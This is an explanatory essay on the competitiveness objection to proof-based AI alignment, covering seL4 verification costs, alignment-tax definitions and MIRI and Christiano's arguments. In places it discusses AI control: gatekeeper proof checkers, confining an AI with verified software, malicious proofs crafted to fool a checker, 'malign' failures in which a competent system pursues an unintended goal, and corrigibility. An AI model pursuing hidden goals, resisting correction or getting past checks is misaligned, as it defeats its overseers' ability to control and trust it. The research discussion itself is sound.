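# Can Proof-Based AI Alignment Keep Up? The Competitiveness Objection Before and After Cheap Machine Proof

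## What the competitiveness objection claims

Proof-based alignment is any plan for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe that bases confidence in its safety on formal proofs. A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a logical language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. Engineers already use such proofs for software that must not fail, such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to get the same kind of guarantee for an AI. It would cover every situation the system may meet, whereas testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

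The competitiveness objection was the standard reply to proof-based alignment before 2023. It held that proofs took so much time and skilled labour that a developer who insisted on a proof of safety would finish late, overspend or settle for a weaker system, and rivals who skipped the proofs would build the AI that people use. One can raise this objection and still think a proof of safety well worth having. Language models can now write, in hours, formal proofs of a kind that once took specialists years, which weakens part of the objection. The objection combines several claims that may be true or false separately, so it is hard to say how much weaker it is without assessing each one.

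### A proof about a sorting function

Take a function that sorts lists of numbers. On the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it should return 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. A programmer can test it on that list and on a thousand others, and it may still fail on the next one. A formal proof covers every list at once, but somebody must first write down what "sorts" means. That precise statement of what a system must do is its specification. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives one with two conditions. A function *f* is correct if, for every list *x*:

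sorted(*f*(*x*)) and permutation(*x*, *f*(*x*))

In words, the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returns the empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The proof that the output is in order is by induction. The empty list is in order, and inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it in order, so the final output is in order however long the input is. A similar induction shows that no insertion loses or duplicates an element. The reader of the chapter writes the program and both proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) for writing and checking formal proofs. This is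 an example of formal verification, which means proving that a program, chip or network satisfies its specification for every permitted input.

The guarantee covers only what the specification states. The chapter's specification leaves out running time, so a sorting function would count as correct however slowly it ran.

### Why checking was cheap and finding was not

Each step of a formal proof applies a fixed rule to earlier steps or definitions, so a checker only has to confirm that the rule applies. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), puts Lean's reference checker, the kernel, at about 8,000 lines of code. The rest of the proof assistant, along with any AI attached to it, is untrusted search. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to that checker, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Under this criterion, the search can be arbitrarily complicated as long as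 it ends in a proof that a small core can check.

To find a proof, the author has to choose at every step which fact to establish first, what to do induction on, or how to phrase a definition. In the sorting chapter, for example, "in order" can be defined by comparing each element with its neighbour or by comparing every pair of positions in the list. The definitions are equivalent, but the correctness proof is much harder from the second. It is easier to prove the result for neighbours and then prove the two definitions equivalent, but the rules of logic don't indicate this approach. Freer and Subramanian note that being able to state a problem in Lean doesn't guarantee that automation will find the proof, and that a missing piece of background theory can take more work than the theorem somebody wanted. Before language models, people did most of this work. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, the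 system's tutorial, says that proofs justified down to the axioms typically need much more input from users than automated methods do.

Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, an unreliable author can still be useful. In a language-model prover, the model proposes formal proofs and a proof assistant accepts or rejects them, so a bad proposal wastes computing time but does little other harm. A malicious proposal, however, could be designed to change how the software reads the theorem. For high-risk uses, the reference manual for the proof assistant Lean therefore describes a tool that builds the proof in isolation, rechecks it with Lean's kernel and confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

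### What a safety proof could be about

"Proving an AI safe" can mean at least three different things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The most ambitious is a proof about the learned component, the part of the system (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code. Such a proof would show that the network's output has some property for every permitted input. The sorting proof could follow the program because a programmer had arranged it for a reason. A trained network offers no such reasoning to follow, because it is a very large collection of numbers that an optimisation process adjusted until the outputs scored well.

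One can instead leave the network as it is and require a proof for each output. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this approach for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources. The system publishes a safety policy, each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the program. For their test programs, which filtered network packets, loading and checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. If the untrusted source is an AI, the proof checker acts as a gatekeeper that allows an action only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. This works most directly when the output is code. If the output is an instruction to open a valve, proving that the instruction is safe also requires a world model, a formal description of the environment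 in which the AI acts.

The ordinary software around the AI isolates it from the network, holds its passwords and decides which files it may touch. People write this software, so the established methods apply. Freer and Subramanian cite Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may do what, where a Lean model and its proofs exposed four bugs that testing had missed. They also prove a toy version of one such rule, that a single "deny" anywhere in a list of policies overrides every "allow". A proof of this sort can show that an AI never gets access to a file its policy forbids, but it doesn't cover what the AI does with the files it may open.

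### Competitive methods and the alignment tax

The term "competitive" comes from a 2017 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called for alignment methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. A method is secure if it works even under adversarial conditions, and scalable if it keeps working as machine learning becomes more powerful. It is competitive if the resulting AI is as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. A competitive method can't require much extra engineering, data or computation, or stop developers from using a useful technique. Christiano noted that developers can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much they give up. He also defined competitiveness more exactly, as requiring the share of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead to shrink towards zero as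 AI systems grow more powerful.

Formal proofs look strong on security, for which Christiano wanted argument and analysis as well as experiments, but they have trouble with competitiveness. He required competitiveness mainly because a developer cannot adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If safe systems are less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk, and only coordination can prevent that. Regulation is already difficult within one country, and it is harder between countries because a government that holds back its own AI industry may see a less careful country's industry overtake it. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but the greater the loss, the harder it is to reach the necessary agreement.

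Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost or lost capability of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, and its popularity to Christiano. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term, by markovial and Dakara, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to skip alignment. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The tax can also be negative if an alignment method makes the system perform better, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls an "alignment subsidy".

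Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method can have one without the other. A proof that takes five years to write but leaves the system unchanged fails only on training competitiveness. A gatekeeper that takes almost no effort to install fails on performance competitiveness if it blocks most useful actions because nobody can prove them safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

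### Absolute and relative cost

All these definitions compare a system with an alternative. Suppose that a system costs *B* to build without proofs and that proving it costs a further *P*. What matters for competition is the ratio of the two totals:

(*B* + *P*) / *B* = 1 + *P*/*B*

A fall in *P* helps only if *B* does not fall as fast. Language models write both proofs and ordinary code. If they make both cheaper by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. If they cut the cost of ordinary code by more, the proved system becomes less competitive even though proofs are cheaper. The same holds for time. A report that a proof took a day instead of a year is evidence about *P*, but by itself it does not settle the objection.

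The alternative may also have been made safer by other methods, some of which cost little. OpenAI made InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3 by training on human judgements of its answers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a rough guess that this work cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most customers preferred the result, so the performance tax was negative on the tasks they cared about. Such training proves nothing about the model, but buyers will compare its cost with the cost of a proof.

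The tolerable ratio depends on the setting. Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch. AI systems that do alignment research do not compete for customers in the same way, and he thinks a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for them. If the research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

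### The six claims

The *speed* claim is that proofs arrive too late. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors or not much later. He imagines a race in which the first AI past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners win outright. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses that race if it needs 100 more days. Yudkowsky's page *aligning adds time* puts the delay for aligned AI in general at at least 50% more time than a project that cuts every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. The delay from proofs is the difference in calendar time to release with and without them. Proof work that runs alongside other work and finishes before it doesn't delay release.

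*Cost* covers money, computation and people. People may be the tightest constraint, because few engineers can write specifications and proofs in a proof assistant, and a larger budget does not quickly produce more of them. The test is the ratio *P*/*B* and how much expert attention the work still needs once machines write the proofs. It also matters whether a developer does the work once, for a component that many systems share, or again for each system.

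The *maintenance* claim is that proofs cannot keep up with changes to software after release. A proof concerns one exact version of the code, so a change to the code, the specification or the proof tool can break it, and somebody must then repair it. Proof assistants help locate the damage. Freer and Subramanian report an example from the mathematician Terence Tao. To improve a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11, he changes the number, and the software flags the later steps that need another look. A fair test of the claim would follow a system through many revisions and compare the effort per revision with that for unproved software, because a first proof that took little effort is weak evidence that maintaining it will too.

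A proved system may also be slower or less capable, either because its designers kept it simple enough to prove something about it or because a gatekeeper refuses useful actions. This is the *performance penalty*. Leike measures it as the extra computation the aligned system needs, while running, to match the unaligned one. A system that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a penalty of 100%. Proofs do not always slow a system down. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran faster than other safe versions, because a program with a proof no longer needs safety checks while it runs.

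These four claims assume that there is something definite to prove and a way to prove it. The *specification* claim denies the first assumption for the properties people care about most. Sorting can be defined in one line, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not harm people". Even for sorting, Software Foundations concedes that no proof can show that the specification is the right one, since the requirement begins as an informal idea. Stating it in two ways and proving them equivalent adds some confidence. For an AI that acts in the world, the world model is open to the same doubt. Developers who train on human judgements don't need a formal specification, so proof is again being compared with an easier alternative. To answer the claim, someone must write and review a specification that would exclude the harms in question, quickly and cheaply enough for a developer to stay competitive.

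The last claim, about *learned components*, is that methods that work on human-written code do not carry over to the trained networks on which modern AI's abilities depend. Proofs about each output or about the surrounding software can avoid this problem, but they guarantee less. Where safety depends on what the network itself will do, refuting the claim would require proving a useful property of a network of the size and type that competitors deploy, at a cost proportionate to that of training it. A proof about a much smaller network, or about one whose designers gave up capability to make it provable, would not be enough.

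## What it cost to prove software correct before language models

Versions of the speed, cost and maintenance claims are older than AI alignment. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that formal verification would fail for ordinary software. By their account nobody had yet verified a working system, so they argued from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own words, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. A proof about a program would get none of this attention, because it would be a very long chain of trivial steps. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof. They thought such a proof would be worthless because nobody would read it.

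De Millo and colleagues also argued that software in use changes too often for proofs to keep up. The specification of a real system can fill volumes (the payroll of the French National Railroad used more than 3,000 pay rates), and it may change daily or hourly. A fanatical researcher might spend two or three years on a proof, but only if the software stayed the same in the meantime. They saw no reason why a proof should carry over even to a program that differed by a single line. In a *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited them with excellent observations but objected that they had left readers a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

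### What the seL4 team proved

Thirty years later, the seL4 project provided measurements. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the code that needs that control and leaves everything else, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle.

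The theorem, which the team's summary article *seL4* explains, is functional correctness: the C code never does anything that the specification rules out. The proof has two steps, because there are two specifications:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the layers differ. The abstract specification allows it to pick any thread (a strand of execution within a program) that is ready to run. The executable specification requires it to search the queues in order of priority. The C code implements that search with pointers and arrays. Because the team proved each layer faithful to the one above it, the C code is also faithful to the abstract specification.

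It follows that seL4 has no buffer overflows, never follows a null pointer and returns from every call. These guarantees depend on the 2009 proof's assumptions that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The proof also covered only a single processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that removed the assumption about the compiler and showed that the kernel can keep one program's data secret from another.

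Proving the C code correct turned up another 144 bugs after testing and months of student use had found 16. Most of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The finished proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by the Trustworthy Systems team, compares a printout to a stack of paper half a metre high. Klein says in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that no one on the team could keep all of it in mind. So De Millo and colleagues were right that such proofs would be enormous and that people wouldn't read them through, but wrong that this made the proofs worthless, because a small trusted checker can verify them.

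### From person-years to days per line

Published figures for the effort range from 2.2 to 25 person-years. They are largely consistent once one knows what each of them counts.

| Person-years | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and writing the kernel | Klein and colleagues |
| 11 | Proofs specific to seL4 | Klein and colleagues |
| About 12 | The kernel verification itself | Klein |
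| 20.5 | All work on the correctness proof, including 9 on reusable tools and libraries | Klein and colleagues |
| 22.7 | Kernel and correctness proof together | Klein and colleagues |
| About 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and discarded models | Klein |
| 8 (estimate) | A similar new kernel with its proof, reusing the tools | Klein and colleagues |

Half a year spent writing the formal specifications accounts for most of the difference between 11 and 12. Other estimates for repeating the work are 8 to 10 person-years and "less than 10".

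At 220 working days a year, the 20.5 person-years of proof work come to 4,510 person-days, or 0.52 for each of the 8,700 lines of C. Excluding work on the reusable tools lowers this to 0.29 person-days a line, and a repeat, with an estimated 6 person-years for the proof, would take 0.15. Writing the kernel took 0.06 person-days a line, which is less than half an hour.

The proof added far less calendar time than the figure of 20 person-years suggests, because the kernel and its proof were developed in parallel from 2005. According to the project's timeline, the developers finished writing the C code in November 2007, and the proof was complete in July 2009. A developer who refused to release the kernel before the proof was done would have waited about 20 months, which is long enough for a commercial rival to do a lot.

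### Two, five or ten times the price

The seL4 team disputed that its proof was expensive, comparing it first with security certification. The Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, grades products from EAL1 to EAL7, and an industry rule of thumb puts EAL6 at $1,000 per line of code. Klein and colleagues calculated that seL4 cost $362 per line, including the proof, and that a repeat would cost $127. They argued that the result was also stronger, since even EAL7 requires no formal proof about the code itself. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) went further and declared that affordability was no longer a barrier. That white paper came from NICTA and General Dynamics, a defence contractor that planned to sell products built on seL4.

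The early version of this claim was much too strong. *Correct OS kernel?*, a 2009 magazine article by Klein, used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, which put the cost of certification at $87 million, against a deliberately high estimate of $6 million for the project. The team later said that the same $10,000 figure in another of its papers was an embarrassing typo for $1,000. At $1,000 per line, certification would cost $8.7 million, which is about one and a half times the project estimate instead of more than fourteen times. Klein also conceded that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security properties.

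Few developers buy EAL6 certification, so competitiveness depends more on the price of good ordinary software. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, estimated that seL4 cost two to three times as much as a comparable unverified kernel. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimated that it cost about five times as much as traditional good-quality engineering.

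These multiples differ mainly because they compare different measures of effort against different baselines. Heiser compared seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family that took about 6 person-years. Excluding the work on reusable tools, seL4 took 13.7 person-years, 2.3 times as much. A standard estimating program gives 4 person-years for a kernel of seL4's size, and the full 22.7 person-years spent on seL4 is 5.7 times that. Repeating the project would take an estimated 8 person-years, twice the program's figure.

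If the baseline is instead what the seL4 developers spent on writing the kernel, the ratio of proved to unproved cost is 22.7 to 2.2, or about ten. This ratio probably overstates the cost of the proof. The developers worked quickly partly because they first built a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which the proof team needed anyway, and the team believes that the prototype saved money. Heiser adds that Pistachio's total omits years of later bug-hunting, which seL4 should largely avoid. But even the lowest of these figures is double the cost of unproved software, and it is an estimate for a project that nobody had carried out.

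### Lines of proof are a poor measure

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser rejects the common practice of comparing verification projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. This measure makes seL4 look inefficient and makes newer projects appear to need several times less effort. Heiser, too, uses a sorting function as his example. A proof that the function sorts numbers without losing or duplicating any is longer than a proof that covers only their order, but the code is the same, so the more thorough project gets the worse score. He also corrects the usual figures for seL4, noting that people wrote about 165,000 lines of the proof by hand and software generated the rest.

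The line counts for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, are hard to interpret. Heiser lists 6,500 lines of code and 95,000 lines of proof, a ratio of 15 to 1, which is slightly lower than seL4's 19 to 1. But its specification has only 1,400 lines, against 4,900 for seL4, so CertiKOS needed twice as much proof for each line of specification. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of CertiKOS code. The gap may come from what each count includes, since CertiKOS also relies on libraries from CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert itself became a commercial product, so seL4 was not the only large proof project to be used outside research. Both kernels support the claim that full verification took a great deal of proof, but their line counts can't show which team worked more efficiently.

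*Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports measurements on six sets of proofs, four of them from seL4. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in the statement to be proved, and working time grew in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these results suggest that doubling the size of a specification takes about four times the work. In a wider study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, the quadratic relationship held for only about 50, with software proofs prominent among them.

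If the rule does hold, dividing a system into parts should help. Suppose that the work is proportional to *S*², where *S* is the size of the specification. Then *k* independent parts of equal size need

*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*

so ten parts would need a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this argument vastly over-simplified, because somebody must also prove that the parts work together. He doubts that it would have helped with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else.

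Heiser's group had tried another way to save labour. Cogent is a programming language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct, so people only have to prove the higher-level program correct. In his 2016 post, Heiser reported 0.6 person-years of proof per thousand lines for two operations of a file system, against 1.4 for seL4. These were small pieces of code, and he warned against reading too much into the figures. The file systems also used about twice as much processor time as hand-written C.

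### How a small edit breaks a distant proof

Most of the seL4 proof concerns invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every kernel operation. The team proved about 80 of them on the executable specification. Even when an invariant described a single data structure, the team had to show that every operation preserved it, because a stray write anywhere in the kernel could violate it. With *m* invariants and *n* operations, this requires *m* × *n* proofs. Each proof may assume that all the invariants hold when the operation begins, so a change that breaks one invariant can also break the proofs of others.

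Suppose every thread in the queue waiting for the processor must be ready to run, and the scheduler relies on this invariant to start the first thread without checking it. A programmer then speeds up the message-passing code by leaving a thread in the queue while it waits for a reply, since the thread will probably be ready again soon.

The proof that message passing preserves the invariant now fails because the invariant is no longer true. The programmer can weaken it to "every thread in the queue is either ready or waiting for a reply". That repairs the first proof but breaks the scheduler's, which relied on the stronger version, even though nobody has changed the scheduler. The scheduler now needs an extra check and a new proof. The programmer must also recheck every other operation, since it may now start from a state that its old proof excluded. In a large project the broken step can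 be far from the edit. Ahn and colleagues count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in seL4, linked in long chains across many files.

The first seL4 scheduler left blocked threads in the queue and removed them later, which could cause long delays. The developers redesigned it to keep blocked threads out of the queue, which introduced a new invariant that every queued thread is ready to run. Proving the new version took nine person-months.

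The effort needed for other changes varied widely. According to Klein and colleagues, a local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and about a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%. The new proofs took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the effort spent on verification up to then.

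In the worst case, a change to less than 5% of seL4's code took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The change added reply capabilities. A capability in seL4 is a token that gives a program the right to use some object, and creating or deleting one safely requires many conditions to hold. The kernel creates a reply capability when a message arrives and deletes it after a single use. This meant capabilities were now created and deleted in places where nobody had proved those conditions, and some of the conditions turned out to be false. The team had to write special-case proofs or alter invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

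De Millo and colleagues therefore overstated their case about change. Most of the proof still stood after most edits, and the team's software reran it after every change to show which parts had broken. Potts and colleagues count this as an advantage over conventional certification, where engineers must repeat an expensive informal review. Verified code also needed no edits to fix implementation bugs, which are a common reason for changing code. But the 1979 paper was right that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences. A manager who approves a 5% change can't tell from its size whether it will take a week or a year.

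Proof work also made the team slower to adopt improvements. Developers tried new features in an experimental branch and moved them into the main kernel only after talking to the verification team. In 2014 the verified kernel needed 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, while the best unverified version needed 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but they didn't expect every optimisation to be worth a new proof, because the gains were small and the code kept changing.

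### How far the method reached

The team dealt with the problem of size mainly by verifying as little as possible. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of unverified code, but its security depends only on seL4 and a manager program of about 2,000 lines, which wipes everything when the user switches networks. Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, used seL4 in a similar way. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that professional attackers who had full control of a Linux system on board could not break out of it. A plan to confine an AI with verified software would rely on the same arrangement.

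Full verification of large programs remained impractical. In 2009 Klein thought it possible for about 10,000 lines of code, perhaps 50,000. A year later he judged it infeasible for systems of millions of lines and unsuited to casual software development. Most of the verification engineers had no PhD, and many learned to use a proof assistant on the job, though Klein advised having at least one experienced expert and several people who knew operating systems well. By 2017 the proofs had passed 600,000 lines, partly because the team had proved new properties, and the specialists who understood the proofs had to keep updating them. The team had shown that a small, expert group could prove about 10,000 lines of code correct if the design stayed fairly stable and somebody was willing to pay at least twice the ordinary price.

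## How alignment researchers argued from cost, 2013–2022

At first, alignment researchers argued more about what proofs could establish than about how much work they would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky helped found, had a reputation for wanting proof above all. It hoped for a "friendly" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking and is reliably good for humanity. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, answered in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that nobody could keep such a promise.

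### What MIRI wanted from proofs

Muehlhauser took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians believe is hard but have never proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen text, which Rabin's formal requirements hadn't covered. In another case, researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later a different team broke the scheme because the proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof assistant guards against errors in a proof, but not against attacks that the formal requirements leave out.

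Muehlhauser still thought that something as complex as friendly AGI needed proofs: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." A 2005 comment by Yudkowsky, which Muehlhauser quotes, helps to explain why. Yudkowsky expected an AGI to improve itself by rewriting its own code. Suppose it does so 10,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The chance that all of them are harmless is

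0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the logic is consistent, Yudkowsky wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would write these proofs once it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician, so he didn't expect people to write them all. The plan therefore depended little on the price of human proof work and much more on the kind of AI that people built. In 2008 he had described programmers who understood intelligence deeply enough to create, along a planned path, a mind that could modify itself in provably correct ways. A trained network is a very different starting point. Muehlhauser allowed for a more modest plan, in which only the top control layer of an early AGI would be simple enough to prove correct.

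### What verification researchers told MIRI

In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), Muehlhauser described two cultures he had noticed among AI scientists. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to belonged to the first, whose members build a working system with ordinary methods and try to make it safe near the end. People who worked on safety-critical systems tended to belong to the second, whose members believe that strong guarantees usually require designing for safety from the start.

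The verification researchers he interviewed in 2014 sided with the second. Gerwin Klein told MIRI that proving a kernel like seL4 would cost significantly more if nobody had designed it for verification. He thought it unlikely that anyone would try, though better techniques might change that in five to ten years. Kathleen Fisher, who managed a secure-vehicles programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave MIRI a reason. A program is correct because certain invariants hold, but these often exist only in the programmer's head, so someone who verifies the code later has to rediscover them.

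Muehlhauser also suggested to Fisher that verifiable systems take longer to build because the work is more serial. A team building software to choose advertisements can combine pieces from many places and see what works. In a verifiable design, many choices depend on earlier ones, so people can do less of the work in parallel. Fisher agreed. This early form of the speed claim was strong because a larger budget does little to shorten work that must be done in order. Fisher added that research on new capabilities generally outpaces research on securing them, because nobody is interested in the security of a capability until someone has shown that it is possible. Companies also see security as a cost, while new capabilities bring in money.

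Both researchers had a way to reduce the amount of proof needed, called a simplex architecture. In an aircraft, for example, a complex controller flies until the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. Then a simple controller takes over and flies home or lands. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switch between controllers, but not the complex controller. Fisher considered this feasible with the technology of the time. The method needs limits that engineers can write down and a safe fallback. An aircraft has both, but they are harder to define for an AI that gives advice or writes software. Klein acknowledged that the architecture doesn't work for everything.

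Klein also expected proofs to become cheaper. Once his team had proved that seL4's code matched its abstract specification, they could prove that the kernel protected data from unauthorised changes by reasoning about the specification alone, which took a twentieth of the effort. His group had some early success in generating both code and its proofs from specifications, and he thought this could make high-assurance systems much cheaper if it worked at scale.

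### The case for making AI verifiable

Supporters of proof could point out that testing was poorly suited to autonomous systems. AI researcher Steve Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems (2013) called mathematical proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety, on the grounds that such systems are prone to unintended harmful actions.

In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark included verification in a widely circulated list of research priorities for AI. Verification, as they described it, establishes whether engineers built a system right, not whether they built the right system. They cited seL4 as a sign of what had become possible, but recognised that AI would be harder to verify, because the correctness of ordinary software depends on a known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly understand. One response they suggested was to prove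 that a system acts correctly given the information it has, which avoids the need to model the real environment. They also recognised that learning makes verification harder still.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry turned these difficulties into a research programme, which they first published in 2016 and revised for a wider audience in 2022. Verification, as they describe it, starts from a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E* and, if it doesn't, usually gives an example of how the system fails. Each input becomes a problem when the system learns. For a car that uses a neural network to detect obstacles and brake, *E* must include other drivers and pedestrians, *S* must include a network with a huge number of parameters, and nobody can write a Φ that defines what a pedestrian looks like in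 pixels.

These problems make up three of the paper's five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification and modelling a system that learns. The other two are finding methods that scale to such models and their data, and designing systems that are correct by construction, so that engineers don't have to verify them afterwards. The paper also proposed ways to address these challenges. In the car example, engineers can specify a property of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any obstacle, without defining "pedestrian". This works well for driving because distance is easy to measure, but it helps less with an AI whose possible harms are harder to measure.

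MIRI met that difficulty in its own 2015 paper on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. The researchers stated formal properties that such an AI should have, but reported that they had failed to design an agent that provably had them. The obstacle was the lack of a design for which the theorem was true, rather than the labour of writing a long proof.

### Christiano's worst-case guarantees

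By 2018 researchers were asking how to apply these ideas to existing machine learning. Christiano, who had called for competitive methods the year before, worked on the problem of systems that do well on average but fail catastrophically on rare inputs. He worried mainly about "malign" failures, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended, and less about ordinary mistakes.

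One approach is to train one system to search for inputs that make another cause a catastrophe, and then to train the other not to fail on them. However long the search runs, it may miss some of these inputs. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. Finding the twentieth would take about 12 days and the fortieth nearly 35,000 years, but the fortieth could occur in the real world at any time. Verification would remove this risk by certifying that no input leads to bad behaviour.

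Christiano saw two obstacles to verification, complexity and specification. On complexity, he said it is "really, really hard" to verify anything about a model that does interesting computation. Cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) explained that the network verifiers of the time showed only that a classifier gave the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of one chosen input. But Christiano didn't think the task was clearly doomed, because developers could train a network to be easier to verify and could choose an easy property that it satisfied by a comfortable margin.

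Specification looked worse to him, at first sight an "unfixable deal-breaker". He suggested three partial ways around it.

One proposal was to use a slow, trusted overseer as the specification. Training needs an overseer that answers quickly, but a specification can be slow because nobody has to run it after the system is deployed. Verification could then show that a fast system behaves as well as a slow, reliable one. Someone would still have to produce a trustworthy model of the overseer.

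He next suggested building up that trust in stages. In amplification, a method Christiano had proposed, a person works with several copies of the current AI to oversee the next one. If developers had a trusted model of the first, simplest overseer, they could use verification to carry the trust from each stage to the next.

The last idea was to do without an ordinary specification. The simplest certificate of good behaviour is a list of every input with a check that each is handled well, but such lists are too long to be practical. For example, there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Christiano observed that a certificate may be far shorter if it covers an attacker with extra powers, such as setting values inside the network that no real input would produce. If this stronger attacker can't cause a failure, real inputs can't either. He hoped to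 apply this method to a program that recognises catastrophes, though he admitted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and wouldn't be a traditional proof.

A reader objected that the first two suggestions would take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques assume that checking an output against the specification is fast and uses almost no resources, but here each check would mean consulting a slow overseer. The reader guessed that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more checks than training did, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this depends on the property being verified. If almost any network could satisfy it, while the task itself takes nearly all of the network's capacity, verification might add little to the resources needed. The reader accepted that the problem wasn't a clear obstruction,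 though neither of them had measurements to settle the question.

Christiano later said he was less excited about better tools for proving that a system meets a formal contract than about working out what the contract should be. In a 2018 podcast interview, he called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason that AI safety is a problem, though he then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it. He expected the first developers of powerful AI to have little time to spare and rivals whose systems were almost as good.

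### Proofs against testing

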